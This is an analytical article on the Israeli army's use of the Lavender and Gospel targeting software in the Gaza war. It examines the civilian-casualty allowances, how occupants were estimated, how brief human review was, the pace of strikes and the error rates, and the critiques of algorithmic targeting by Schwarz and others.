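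Under the American method, planners who get a high casualty estimate try a smaller weapon or a different fuze and estimate again. The Israeli officers said that for junior suspects the weapon was chosen first, by price, so the estimate had to include everyone in the building. C. said the only question left was whether the collateral damage allowed an attack, and if it didn't, he moved on to the next name. Another source said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of junior suspects' homes.

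### The allowance, as each officer gave it

Two of the sources said the army decided in the first weeks that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. It had previously accepted no civilian deaths when it assassinated such men. The table gives the figures as the officers reported them.

| When | Target | Civilian deaths accepted | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
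| First week | Junior suspect | 15 | B. |
| First weeks | Junior suspect | Up to 15 | One source, possibly B. |
| First weeks | Junior suspect | Up to 20 | One source, possibly A., who also gave 20 |
| After the first week | Junior suspect | 5 | B. |
| Later | Junior suspect | More than 5, no figure given | B. |
| 17 October 2023 | Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander | About 300 | One source |
| 2 December 2023 | Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander | More than 100 | B. |

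The reported allowances of 15 and 20 civilians may both be correct, since B. said the number went up and down. The limit can hardly have restrained anyone in the first week he described, because he said officers "didn't really count people" in the houses and often couldn't tell whether the residents were at home.

The sources described a standing permission for strikes on junior suspects. They said the same limit on civilian deaths applied whatever the man's rank, importance or age, and that nobody weighed the advantage of killing him against the expected civilian deaths. The military says it makes that assessment for each target. A., who served in a target operation room, said officers needed no special permission for a strike expected to kill 20 civilians, and that the army's international law department had never before approved such a high number so broadly. He was well placed to know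 what his own room was allowed to do, but he may have known less about the lawyers' earlier advice.

The officers disagree on how long this lasted. A. said the policy was in force for most of his service and that the army lowered the number only later. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. But the sources also say the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. If E. is right, the army stopped bombing junior men at about the time it began to adopt their names automatically. The article doesn't resolve this conflict, though the officers may have worked in different rooms with different orders, or E. may have misremembered.

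D. recalled that the limit for strikes on senior commanders varied by rank, with one number for a brigade commander and another for a battalion commander. These numbers limited expected deaths, and the actual toll could be lower. The army had accepted about 300 deaths in the strike on Nofal. A resident of the Bureij camp remembered people pulling around 50 bodies from the rubble on the first day after the strike, though the search went on for five days.

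### Why an allowance of five made attacks difficult

B. complained about the allowance falling from 15 to five because "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". The tracking program alerted officers when a man came home. This was usually at night, when his wife, children and often other relatives were there too. The unguided bomb would kill all of them. A. gave the example of one Hamas operative and ten civilians in a house. An officer could approve that strike with an allowance of 15 or 20, but not five.

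To get below five, he would have had to wait until most of the family went out, use a guided bomb that might spare part of the house, or find the man somewhere else. Each option would have used bombs or staff time that the army was trying to save. B.'s complaint is the article's best evidence that the size of the allowance affected which houses the army bombed, because he had worked under both numbers and remembered the lower one as an obstacle. But he is one officer, and he gave no count of strikes before and after the change.

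### Which officers could use it, and the daily limit

In December 2024 the New York Times published its own investigation of the Israeli rules. It had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped to select and vet targets, according to a Reuters report in Country News. Israel Hayom (2024), citing the investigation, reported that the army issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on many kinds of military target, even if a strike put as many as 20 civilians at risk, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, which does not give the officers' exact rank.

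The figure of 20 matches A.'s, which strengthens both accounts, although some of the same officers may have spoken to both publications. According to The Forward, the army also told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but insisted that it kept within the law.

The Jerusalem Post, also summarising the Times, wrote that mid-ranking officers had never had such freedom, and that the army had previously hit fighters only when they were alone outside. Sources who spoke to +972 and Local Call gave the same account of junior fighters, but said the army had bombed senior commanders at home in earlier wars and had sometimes accepted dozens of civilian deaths. If they are right, the Post's claim about earlier strikes is too sweeping.

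Strikes with much higher estimates of civilian casualties went to more senior officers for approval. The high command approved a few that it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk, according to Country News. The number 20 therefore seems to have been both a standing permission and the threshold for seeking higher approval.

A limit on each strike does not limit the total, because officers can approve as many strikes as they have targets. For two days the army also had a daily limit. Ynet, citing the Times investigation, reported that the command issued an order at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October allowing strikes in Gaza to put a combined total of up to 500 civilians at risk each day. The army would have reached that limit after 25 strikes if each put 20 civilians at risk, or after 100 if each put five at risk. It was bombing about 540 targets a day in that first week, so the limit allowed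 an average of slightly less than one civilian at risk per target. Many of those targets may have had nobody near them, but the limit would soon have restricted a campaign against family homes.

The command removed the limit two days later, and officers could then approve any number of strikes they considered lawful. Military sources told the Times that the limit had been a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt of West Point, who co-wrote the article on uncertainty in targeting law, thought that mid-level officers might have read it as a quota of civilian deaths to use each day. With the limit gone, the allowance for each strike was the only numerical limit left in these accounts.

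### How the army counted the people in a house

An allowance of 15 or five restrains officers only if they know roughly how many people are inside. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time establishing who was in a house and wrote the expected deaths in the target's file. After 7 October, according to the sources in the April 2024 investigation, software did most of this. It took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war, which it worked out from the size of the building and a list of residents, and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left:

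estimate = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood still there

If half the neighbourhood's residents had left, a house that usually held ten people counted as holding five. One source said the calculation was so automatic that it produced fractions of a person. To save time, the army no longer watched the house to check whether the estimate was right.

The software spreads departures evenly across houses, but families tend to leave together. Suppose ten houses had ten residents each, and five of the ten families have fled. The software estimates five people in each house. The total of 50 is correct, but the five occupied houses hold ten people each. With an allowance of five, an officer could approve a strike on any of the ten houses.

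Tracking the suspect to his home probably made the error worse. The program picked houses that a man had just returned to, and his family is more likely to be in such a house than in one chosen at random. If all ten residents of a house have stayed, the software still counts five, so the army could strike the house under an allowance of five, which B. said protected such a family. Some fighters will have sent their families south and stayed behind alone, and the estimate for their houses would be too high.

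People who fled also went to stay with others, and a list of pre-war residents can't show these guests. One source said that the model "was not connected to reality", and recalled that the army had once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together. The article gives no figure for how often this happened. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

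One of the seven intelligence sources in the November 2023 article had been far more confident. "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home," he said. Several of those sources said the army had files with expected deaths for most potential targets, so he may have been describing the files while the later sources were describing who was actually in the houses. He may also have overstated how much the army knew, to support his point that it killed civilians knowingly.

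### The bombing

B. recalled that the air force would come at five in the morning and bomb all the houses his team had marked. By then a suspect might have left. One officer said a target was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house with his family before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Three of the six officers said they had witnessed a strike on a family home when the intended target was absent, and one said this had happened to him many times.

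Officers could have checked again just before the attack that the man was home, as American rules require. One source said they sometimes did, and at other times settled for knowing he had been there within the last few hours. When he was out, the strike killed his family, or someone else's, for no military gain. The casualty allowance could not prevent this because the estimate assumed he was home.

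In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked whether a strike had killed its target and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The sources said the army dropped this check for junior suspects to save time. A source who had spoken to Local Call for an earlier investigation said the air force reported only whether the building had blown up. The officers therefore did not know whether a strike on a junior suspect had killed him or how many civilians it had killed.

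## How long human review took and how many approvals that allows

Public accounts of how long a person spent checking each name range from 20 seconds to five hours. Under a standing permission, no general looks at the file afterwards, so that check could be the only one. The accounts cover different steps of the work and different weeks of the war, so they conflict less than they appear to.

### Twenty seconds, three minutes, five hours

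B. told +972 and Local Call that he spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, checking that the person was a man. The strike then had to pass an examination of collateral damage, and B. didn't say how long that took.

B is probably the only source for the 20-second figure. The article's opening also gives it, citing "one source" who sounds very much like him. A later commentary in +972 Magazine says "intelligence officers" admitted to 20 seconds, but the original article doesn't support the plural.

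Other sources also said the checks were short. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in November 2023 that someone would look over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Another source worked in the army's target directorate, set up in 2019 to produce targets faster. He said he worked through a checklist, had no time to examine targets in depth, and was judged by how many he produced. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, Middle East Eye quoted Israeli intelligence in 2023 as calling human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

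In December 2024 The Washington Post published a more detailed account, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the army's "target factory" around the clock. Many of the analysts there had to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, and the vetting took between three minutes and five hours. The Post doesn't give an average or separate times for people and buildings.

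Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. The army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to corroborate a Lavender prediction. Two people told the Post that the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. He thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

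The Post also describes a check that the +972 officers did not mention. The army obtained photographs of people inside their homes, by a method the soldier wouldn't disclose, and used facial recognition to compare them with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate. The comparison could catch the mistake B. said was most common, where a fighter had given his phone to his brother, because the photograph would show the brother. It couldn't establish that the man in the database was still an active fighter, and some soldiers worried that nobody was checking.

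Later approvers may not have added much scrutiny. Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a person's. An internal audit had found that some of the language software misinterpreted Arabic slang, but commanders could not tell from these reports which findings depended on that software.

### The military's answer

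The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) responded to the press reports in a June 2024 statement, which it has since updated. It wrote that a trained analyst always identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for treating him as a target, and the commander must weigh military advantage against civilian harm for each strike, "not categorically".

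The statement mostly describes what the IDF's directives require. It doesn't give review times, the number of analysts or the share of nominations that analysts reject, any of which would help to test the officers' accounts. Some of it is compatible with those accounts, since the directives require an officer's approval and B. gave his in 20 seconds. But checking that a target is male adds no evidence that he belongs to Hamas, so a strike that B. approved in this way relied on Lavender alone, which the IDF says its rules forbid. Either officers broke the directives or someone above them had allowed the practice.

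In its April 2024 response to the Guardian, the IDF went further and denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. That is hard to believe, because three people told the Post that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants, and the commander of the army's data science centre had described such a ranking in his 2023 lecture. The IDF also told the Guardian that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. This may well be true even if, as three officers said, junior suspects got unguided bombs, since those strikes were only part of the campaign.

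According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

### Was the 20-second account wrong?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) question the officers' account in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a paper mainly about an experiment with West Point cadets. They call it "likely incorrect" that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, and write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The footnote cites only the Post's investigation.

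The Post article partly supports them. The shortest vetting time it reports is three minutes, nine times B.'s 20 seconds, so 20 seconds was not the general rule at the target factory. But it also reports strikes with no corroboration and periods when staff checked only the target's sex, as B. described. Checks of a few seconds therefore probably did happen, though not everywhere or all the time.

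The footnote also changes the claim. Kahn and colleagues reject the idea that operators "would only have seconds", which implies a deadline, but B. mentioned none. He spent 20 seconds because his superiors asked for nothing more. +972 and Local Call made the same point about the confidence levels that commanders accepted, reporting that the army knew of an error rate of about 10 per cent and authorised the lists anyway. That explains why the checks were short, and it is not evidence that operators took longer.

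Reviews most likely got shorter during the first weeks and varied between units. B. himself said officers checked more at first. Some people may have spoken to both publications, so the Post's reporting can't be treated as fully independent confirmation.

A short check can still be a careful one. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, from early November 2023, describes an anti-tank squad that a sensor spotted as it prepared to fire at Israeli troops. Within six minutes, intelligence staff had located the squad and assigned a jet. Men aiming a missile are almost certainly fighters, but a man asleep at home could be a fighter or someone who now has a fighter's old phone.

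### The hours in 37,000 names

The table shows how long it would take to review every name on Lavender's list at its peak. It assumes that staff review each name once and that each reviewer works eight full hours a day. The figure of 300 reviewers overstates the number available, since it counts the target factory's whole staff and only some of them vetted targets.

| Time per name | Total work | Ten reviewers | 300 reviewers |
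|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2.6 days | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 23 days | About 6 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 2,313 days (over six years) | 77 days |

Whether review was "not feasible at all" depends on what counts as a review. Three hundred people could have spent three minutes on each name and finished the list in a single working day. If they had instead spent five hours on one name in ten and three minutes on each of the others, the list would have taken about 20,200 hours, or eight and a half working days for 300 people.

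B. made dozens of checks each day. If he made 60, they took 20 minutes in total. At three minutes each, they would have taken three hours, which is a lot for an officer with other duties but not impossible.

Even with more time, analysts might not have found a second source for many junior members of Hamas, because Israel, according to B., hadn't tracked them before the war. Without one, an army that kept the two-source rule would have had to leave those men off the list.

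### How fast the army found and struck targets

The best-known production figure, 100 targets a day, comes from a 2023 interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He was talking about the 11-day war of May 2021, not the war that began in October 2023. He said the army attacked half of those targets, which would be about 550 over the 11 days. The Post cites a lecture in which a commander put the number of targets struck with the help of data science in the 2021 war at 450, so Kochavi's figure is plausible for that war.

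Kochavi compared that rate with an earlier one of 50 targets a year in Gaza, which would make the new system about 730 times as fast. He had claimed much less at a military intelligence conference, where JNS's *IDF identifies as many targets in a month* quotes him as saying that the army now produced a year's worth of targets in "a month or two". For Gaza, that would be roughly one target a day. The higher rate may reflect the greater volume of signals and movement during a war, or less strict criteria for what counted as a target.

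Ynetnews gives an average of 150 new targets a day for the autumn of 2023, but the army was striking far more than that. Each daily rate below is a total divided by the number of days it covers. The army's spokesman announced the total for 2 November, which Ghana News Agency's *Israel says it has hit more than 12,000 targets in Gaza* reported. The other totals come from the military or +972 Magazine.

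| Period | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 war | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 war | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 war | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| May 2021 war | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 7–11 October 2023 | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| 7 October to 2 November 2023 | Over 12,000 | 27 | 444 |
| 7 October to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

At 150 a day, the directorate would have produced about 4,000 of the 12,000 targets in the 27 days to 2 November, so the other 8,000 must have come from somewhere else. Ynetnews says the directorate entered the war with "several thousand" targets and had since tripled its list. If it tripled the list to 12,000, it began with 4,000 and added 8,000, or about 300 a day, twice the 150 a day given in the same article. Perhaps units at the front found many of the targets themselves, or one of the numbers is imprecise.

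Either way, the stock of targets would not have lasted. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of worthwhile targets after ten days in 2021 and after three weeks in 2014, at only 100 to 200 strikes a day. If the army began with 4,000 targets, added 150 a day and struck 440 a day, it would have run out after 4,000 ÷ (440 − 150), or about 14 days. +972 and Local Call report that the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale at about that point. The starting stock is a guess, and 6,000 targets would have lasted three weeks, so the match may be a coincidence. But the Post reports that the target bank ran low and that the army turned to the Gospel to refill it.

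Two other figures are inconsistent with the army's totals. The historian Adam Raz told the Post that at the height of the bombing the army hit roughly two targets a minute. At that rate it would have hit 2,880 a day and passed 12,000 in less than five days, so the figure can only describe short bursts. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, an Antiwar.com summary of Nahum Barnea's reporting in Ynet, reports that the chief of staff told the prime minister on 9 October that the army was bombing 1,500 targets a day. The army's own total for the first five days rules that out. It dropped 6,000 bombs in those days, or 1,200 a day, so he may have been counting bombs.

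According to the same report, Netanyahu asked why the number wasn't 5,000 and was told that the army lacked the intelligence. This is a third-hand account of a private meeting. If it is accurate, the army was short of targets rather than aircraft on the third day.

### What limits the number of strikes in a day

The slowest step sets the pace. In a simple model:

strikes per day = the smaller of A and s × (the smaller of N and R)

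Each day, staff and software nominate N targets, reviewers can check R, and the available aircraft can hit A. The share of checked targets that fall within the casualty allowance is s. The model assumes that reviewers reject nobody.

In a hypothetical case, ten reviewers each work eight hours a day. Together they can check 14,400 names a day at 20 seconds each, 1,600 at three minutes or 16 at five hours. In this example, a quarter of the houses pass under an allowance of 5 and three quarters pass under an allowance of 15. The aircraft can hit 540 targets a day, roughly the Israeli air force's rate in the first five days.

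| Nominations per day | Review time | Allowance | Strikes per day | What would raise the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 minutes | 5 | 25 | More names or a higher allowance |
| 100 | 20 seconds | 5 | 25 | More names or a higher allowance |
| 100 | 20 seconds | 15 | 75 | More names or a higher allowance |
| 1,000 | 3 minutes | 5 | 250 | More names or a higher allowance |
| 1,000 | 3 minutes | 15 | 540 | More aircraft |
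| 1,000 | 5 hours | 15 | 12 | Faster review or more reviewers |

Cutting the review from three minutes to 20 seconds adds no strikes in any of these cases. With 1,000 nominations a day, ten reviewers limit the number of strikes only if they spend more than about five minutes on each name, and 300 reviewers only if they spend more than 2.4 hours. Lowering the score threshold or raising the allowance immediately increases the number of strikes, until no more aircraft are available. The dispute over whether reviews took 20 seconds or three minutes therefore matters much more for how many mistakes get through than for how many strikes the army could approve.

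For the same reason, the number of targets struck by 2 November, 12,000, doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. Ten reviewers spending three minutes on each target would have finished in seven and a half days. With 300 reviewers, each target could have had five hours of review and the work would still have taken only 25 days if they had rejected nothing. Staff had also examined many of the targets before the war.

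One of +972 Magazine's sources said that when the general directive became "Collateral Damage 5", his unit could act on every target file with five expected deaths or fewer. The change of directive thus released a batch of files at once. A security official who had worked on earlier wars said that a house with the same rating "would not always be approved" then, and was approved only if a senior commander was known to live there.

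The estimate of how many people were at home also affects how many targets pass, and staff sometimes made it very quickly. The Post's soldier described a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in the district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a traffic-light display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

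In a hypothetical district of 4,000 residents with 1,000 phones connected, the estimate is that 25 per cent of residents remain. But if half the people still there are small children or have flat batteries, 2,000 remain, or 50 per cent. The soldier said he was stunned by how crude this was. He thought that without the software the army might have phoned people to see if they were home, which would have been more accurate but far slower.

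### How many names were wrong

At 90 per cent accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. If the army's sample held only 300 names, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

which puts the accuracy between 86.6 and 93.4 per cent, and the number of wrong names between about 2,450 and 4,950. This covers only the luck of the draw. The staff who checked the sample could also have made mistakes. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they would have tended to count a man with a fighter's old phone as a correct identification.

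Accuracy should also have fallen whenever officers lowered the score threshold, since that added people with lower scores, who were rated less likely to be militants. A rough check suggests that it had fallen by the time the list reached 37,000 names. At 90 per cent accuracy, 33,300 of them would have been militants. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender was also used to identify members of Islamic Jihad, so 33,300 isn't impossible, but the list would have had to include every Hamas member and at least 3,300 people from Islamic Jihad. If the two groups had 35,000 fighters between them and one in five was missing from the list, 28,000 of the names were right, 9,000 were wrong, and accuracy was 76 per cent. The 35,000 and the one in five are invented for illustration, and Israel's estimate may itself be off by thousands.

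### Civilians killed for each militant

Let p be the share of marked people who really are militants, and c the number of bystanders killed in each strike. Assume that the marked person is always at home and dies, and that all the bystanders are civilians. Out of 100 strikes, 100p kill a militant, 100(1 − p) kill a civilian whom Lavender marked by mistake, and all of them together kill 100c bystanders. Dividing civilians by militants gives

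civilians killed per militant = (c + 1 − p) ÷ p

With p = 0.9 and c = 15, this is 15.1 ÷ 0.9, or 16.8. The table also shows the result for the lower accuracy calculated above.

| Bystanders per strike | 90 per cent accuracy | 76 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 15 | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 22.3 | 26.6 |

Misidentification raises the ratio of civilians to militants killed mainly by lowering the number of militants killed, since the bystanders die whether or not the target was correctly identified. A target's absence has a similar effect. If the target is absent in a quarter of strikes, the ratio for 15 bystanders per strike and 90 per cent accuracy rises from 16.8 to 22.3.

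These results are ceilings for strikes in which every estimate reaches the allowance and is correct. Actual deaths could exceed them if staff undercounted the people in a house. The results would be far too high as forecasts for the whole campaign. United Nations figures cited by +972 Magazine show 11,078 deaths by 11 November 2023, after strikes on about 15,000 targets, or fewer than one death per target. The count left out many bodies still under the rubble, but no plausible number of them would bring the average near 15. Many targets were tunnels, launchers or empty buildings.

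The overall ratio of civilians to militants was also lower. By late November the Hamas-run media office in Gaza had counted 14,800 dead, and the Israeli army estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 militants had been killed. Those figures give between 3.9 and 13.8 civilians per militant. The range is wide because the army's estimate is, and the figures cover every kind of attack. The IDF told the Post that Gaza's health ministry publishes unreliable data, though +972 Magazine wrote that the Palestinian totals did not differ much from Israeli estimates. The ratio was probably higher for strikes on junior suspects at home, often with their families inside, than for the campaign as a whole.

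### Why the total has no limit

Without a daily limit, the maximum number of civilian deaths permitted in a day is the allowance per strike multiplied by the number of strikes. A hundred strikes under an allowance of 15 permit up to 1,500 deaths, while 400 strikes under an allowance of 5 permit up to 2,000. A commander could therefore cut the allowance by two thirds and still permit more deaths than before if software supplied four times as many targets.

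A long list also lets officers replace a strike that the allowance blocks with one that it permits. Suppose aircraft can hit 100 houses a day, expected civilian deaths are within an allowance of 5 at a quarter of the houses on the list, and each approved strike kills three civilians on average. With 100 names a day, officers approve 25 strikes and 75 civilians die. With 400 names, they approve 100 strikes and 300 civilians die, though they may have obeyed the same allowance every time. C. told +972 and Local Call that when the expected harm ruled out one strike, another 36,000 targets were waiting.

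## What studies of targeting organisations found

Ori Schwarz (2026), a sociologist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, set out to explain why the Israeli army used software to pick people one by one. It had another 36,000 targets waiting and could have flattened whole districts without linking each house to a named person. *Technologies of distinction for indiscriminate killing*, published in the journal Big Data & Society, draws on interviews and documents about Israeli intelligence in the first phase of the war. "Distinction" is the rule of war that attackers must tell fighters from civilians.

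According to Schwarz, the army wanted to kill a great many of the enemy, but its procedures required a legal justification for each target. The army used software to produce these individual justifications in very large numbers. So many homes were justified as targets this way that the bombing came to resemble indiscriminate bombing. Schwarz holds that this would be true even if the software never made an error.

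### A reason for every house

The Israeli army already wanted to kill large numbers of militants before the war. Sophia Goodfriend, who interviewed Israeli intelligence veterans for the London Review of Books in 2024, cites the sociologist Yagil Levy's book *Shooting and Not Crying*, which found that by the late 2010s killing had become the army's main measure of effectiveness. Commanders counted the targets their units generated and the percentage of assassinations they carried out. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, wrote in an essay for the AI Now Institute that Israel's strategy needed an unbroken stream of candidate targets.

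It is less certain how much the legal step mattered. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. Goodfriend writes that the new systems let the army bypass many of the analysts, weapons experts and lawyers it once needed. Both could be partly right. If ten lawyers had each worked eight hours a day on the roughly 440 targets the army was striking daily, they would have had about 11 minutes per target. That is enough time to confirm that the file contained a reason for the strike, but seldom enough to check whether the reason was sound.

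Schwarz's argument works if the lawyers read the files quickly, but less well if nobody consulted them, because an army that doesn't consult its lawyers has little need for software to satisfy them.

Officers could also find reasons to choose a target without software. An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in 2023 that Hamas had some presence in every building in Gaza, which meant that officers could always find grounds for bombing a high-rise. Software made the search much easier and extended it from buildings to tens of thousands of people.

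Downey (2025) argues more broadly in *The alibi of AI* that AI targeting exonerates governments that pursue "forever" wars for political ends. That claim is hard to test. Schwarz's narrower version is easier to check because it implies that the army's files contain an individual reason for nearly every house.

### If the software made no errors

Suppose Lavender had been right about all 37,000 people it marked. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents. If the average household had six people, there were some 383,000 households, and with one marked man in each, 37,000 of them, or nearly one in ten, would have contained a militant. Suppose also that a typical building held three households and that the militants lived evenly across Gaza. The share of buildings with at least one militant would then be

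1 − (1 − 0.0965)³ ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter of all residential buildings. The household and building sizes are invented, and militants were surely not spread so evenly. But under a policy that makes every militant a target at home, a list with no mistakes could still justify bombing a large part of a city.

Even if every target had been correctly identified as a militant, most of the dead would still have been civilians. If every strike kills one militant and five bystanders, five of every six dead are civilians, or 83 per cent. With 15 bystanders, the share is 94 per cent. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, citing Israeli military data, also reports that five in six of all Palestinians killed by Israeli forces up to May 2025 were civilians. That figure doesn't confirm the calculation, because it covers every kind of attack and depends on how complete the military's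 count of dead militants was.

The Israeli military told the Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. Even if true, this doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, which concerns the civilians around a correctly identified man. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) similarly argues that some of these targeting decisions may have been intentional or grossly reckless rather than mistaken.

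Additional Protocol I counts a disproportionate attack as one type of indiscriminate attack, so such bombing can be legally indiscriminate even though each strike is aimed at a particular man. The legal question is therefore whether killing each man was worth the expected civilian deaths.

Schwarz's conclusion about perfect software follows only if officers also have permission to bomb junior men at home. A tracker that never erred could have shown officers when a man was alone on a road as readily as when he was at home with his children, and their orders determined which of those moments they used.

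### What the software did in the office

Before the war, an analyst who proposed a target had to find independent sources and keep the entry up to date. Software took over some of these tasks, and a former officer told the Post that the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. One program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around buried rockets. A second analyst can look at such a photograph and disagree about what it shows.

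A Lavender score is harder to dispute. An analyst could click through to the data behind a prediction, but senior commanders could not tell that it was a prediction. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post, adding that even the person preparing the report may not have known the difference.

Two entries on a form can also rest on the same piece of evidence. Suppose Lavender rates a man highly because he shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant, and an analyst then cites the same group as corroboration. The file looks stronger, although nobody has learned anything new about him. The army's rule that corroboration must come from human-derived intelligence guarded against this, which is why relaxing it mattered so much.

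Software also expressed doubt as a number. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the army's early data-mining tools couldn't distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. An equally unsure analyst would have had to write that down, and a superior could have asked why. A score needs no explanation because an officer only has to compare it with a threshold. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israeli target officers were apparently content with an 80 per cent probability that someone was a militant. If that probability was accurate, one in five people with that score was not a militant.

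Third, software met a demand for more names. One of Goodfriend's interviewees, whom she calls David, volunteered for intelligence duty a few days after 7 October. His unit had done only passive surveillance, but the army turned it into a targeting unit when the war began. Many of the people it had watched had no part in Hamas's military operations, yet the unit now treated them as possible targets. David told the London Review of Books that his commander "felt he needed to show some kind of success" to keep the leadership's support. The unit passed its lists to the air force.

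David also said that phone networks had stopped working, and that anyone with links to the military wing had got rid of his phone and gone into hiding. "We were trying to find targets like mad," he said, adding that the commanders "lowered their standards" because they wanted success.

If he is right about the phones, the men who were easiest to track were less likely to be fighters than the men on the list as a whole. If a list marks 100 men, 90 of them militants, and 60 of the militants disappear from the network while everyone else keeps his phone, the army can still track 40 men, 30 of them militants. Militants then make up 90 per cent of the full list but only 75 per cent of the men officers can find.

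David's account concerns one unit, and he doesn't say that Lavender produced its lists, but it shows pressure that had little to do with software. A commander whose superiors judge him by targets has a reason to accept weak evidence from any source. Staff in the target directorate were under the same pressure, since one officer said they were judged by their output. +972 Magazine later reported that in 2023, before the war, the senior officer in charge of the target bank had told the Jerusalem Post that the army could for the first time generate targets faster than it attacked them. The bombing that autumn soon used up the surplus.

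### The "human bottleneck"

In *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), a book published under initials, the commander of Unit 8200 argued for removing people from this work. The Post names him as Yossi Sariel. He wrote the book during a sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington that began in 2019, and he took over the unit in February 2021. +972 and Local Call quote a passage in which he complained of a "human bottleneck" that slowed both the search for new targets and their approval.

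A shortage of people who can find targets slows an army without protecting anyone in particular. Approving targets also takes time, but during that time people can notice that a man is a policeman, or that his family is at home. An engineer who treats both delays as the same bottleneck will see this check only as lost time.

In the book's opening pages, Y.S. argues for teams of people and machines because, he writes, a machine "can't understand context, doesn't have feelings or ethics". His first example is the gunman who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. Y.S. imagines a system that notices an unfamiliar phone in the compound, recognises the man's face and warns police and worshippers before the gunman enters.

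Sending police to check on a stranger at a synagogue is a sensible use of an unreliable prediction, because a mistake leads only to a wasted journey and an apology. After 7 October the army used the same sort of prediction to select homes for bombing, where a mistake kills people and may never be discovered. The human reviewers therefore needed far more time to consider the context than the police would have at the synagogue, but B. said they got 20 seconds.

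Sariel's book concluded that within five years technology could replace 80 per cent of the intelligence analysts who specialised in foreign languages. Sources told the Post that under him and other intelligence leaders, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, engineering and technical staff made up 60 per cent of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. The army therefore partly created the bottleneck itself, since cutting Arabic specialists leaves fewer people able to check what the software has found.

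### From distrust to routine use

Several officers distrusted these tools before the war. Former commanders met to share worries about what two people described to the Post as a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit. An audit found that one language program was less accurate than a human officer would have been. Some leaders also feared that colleagues gave predictions too much weight.

Even so, officers adopted Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war. They described constant demands for more targets, but no improvement to the software in that fortnight. The hand check of several hundred names had put its accuracy at 90 per cent, which they could set against their doubts. The check was reasonable, and better than trusting the software untested, but it could not resolve concerns about how much weight colleagues would give the result.

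Some of the critics had a stake in the dispute over AI and may have exaggerated. The Post's sources say Sariel and his colleagues removed several leaders they considered resistant to AI, and former commanders blame the focus on technology for the failure to foresee Hamas's attack. The audit is better evidence, though the Post learned of it from former officials and gives no error rate.

### Other explanations

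The most obvious rival explanation is that the army widened the war because Israel's political leaders wanted it much wider. The dates support this. The order that let mid-ranking officers put 20 civilians at risk came before the army adopted Lavender's lists, so the lists cannot have caused the order. This is consistent with Schwarz's argument, which begins with an army that already wanted to kill many of the enemy.

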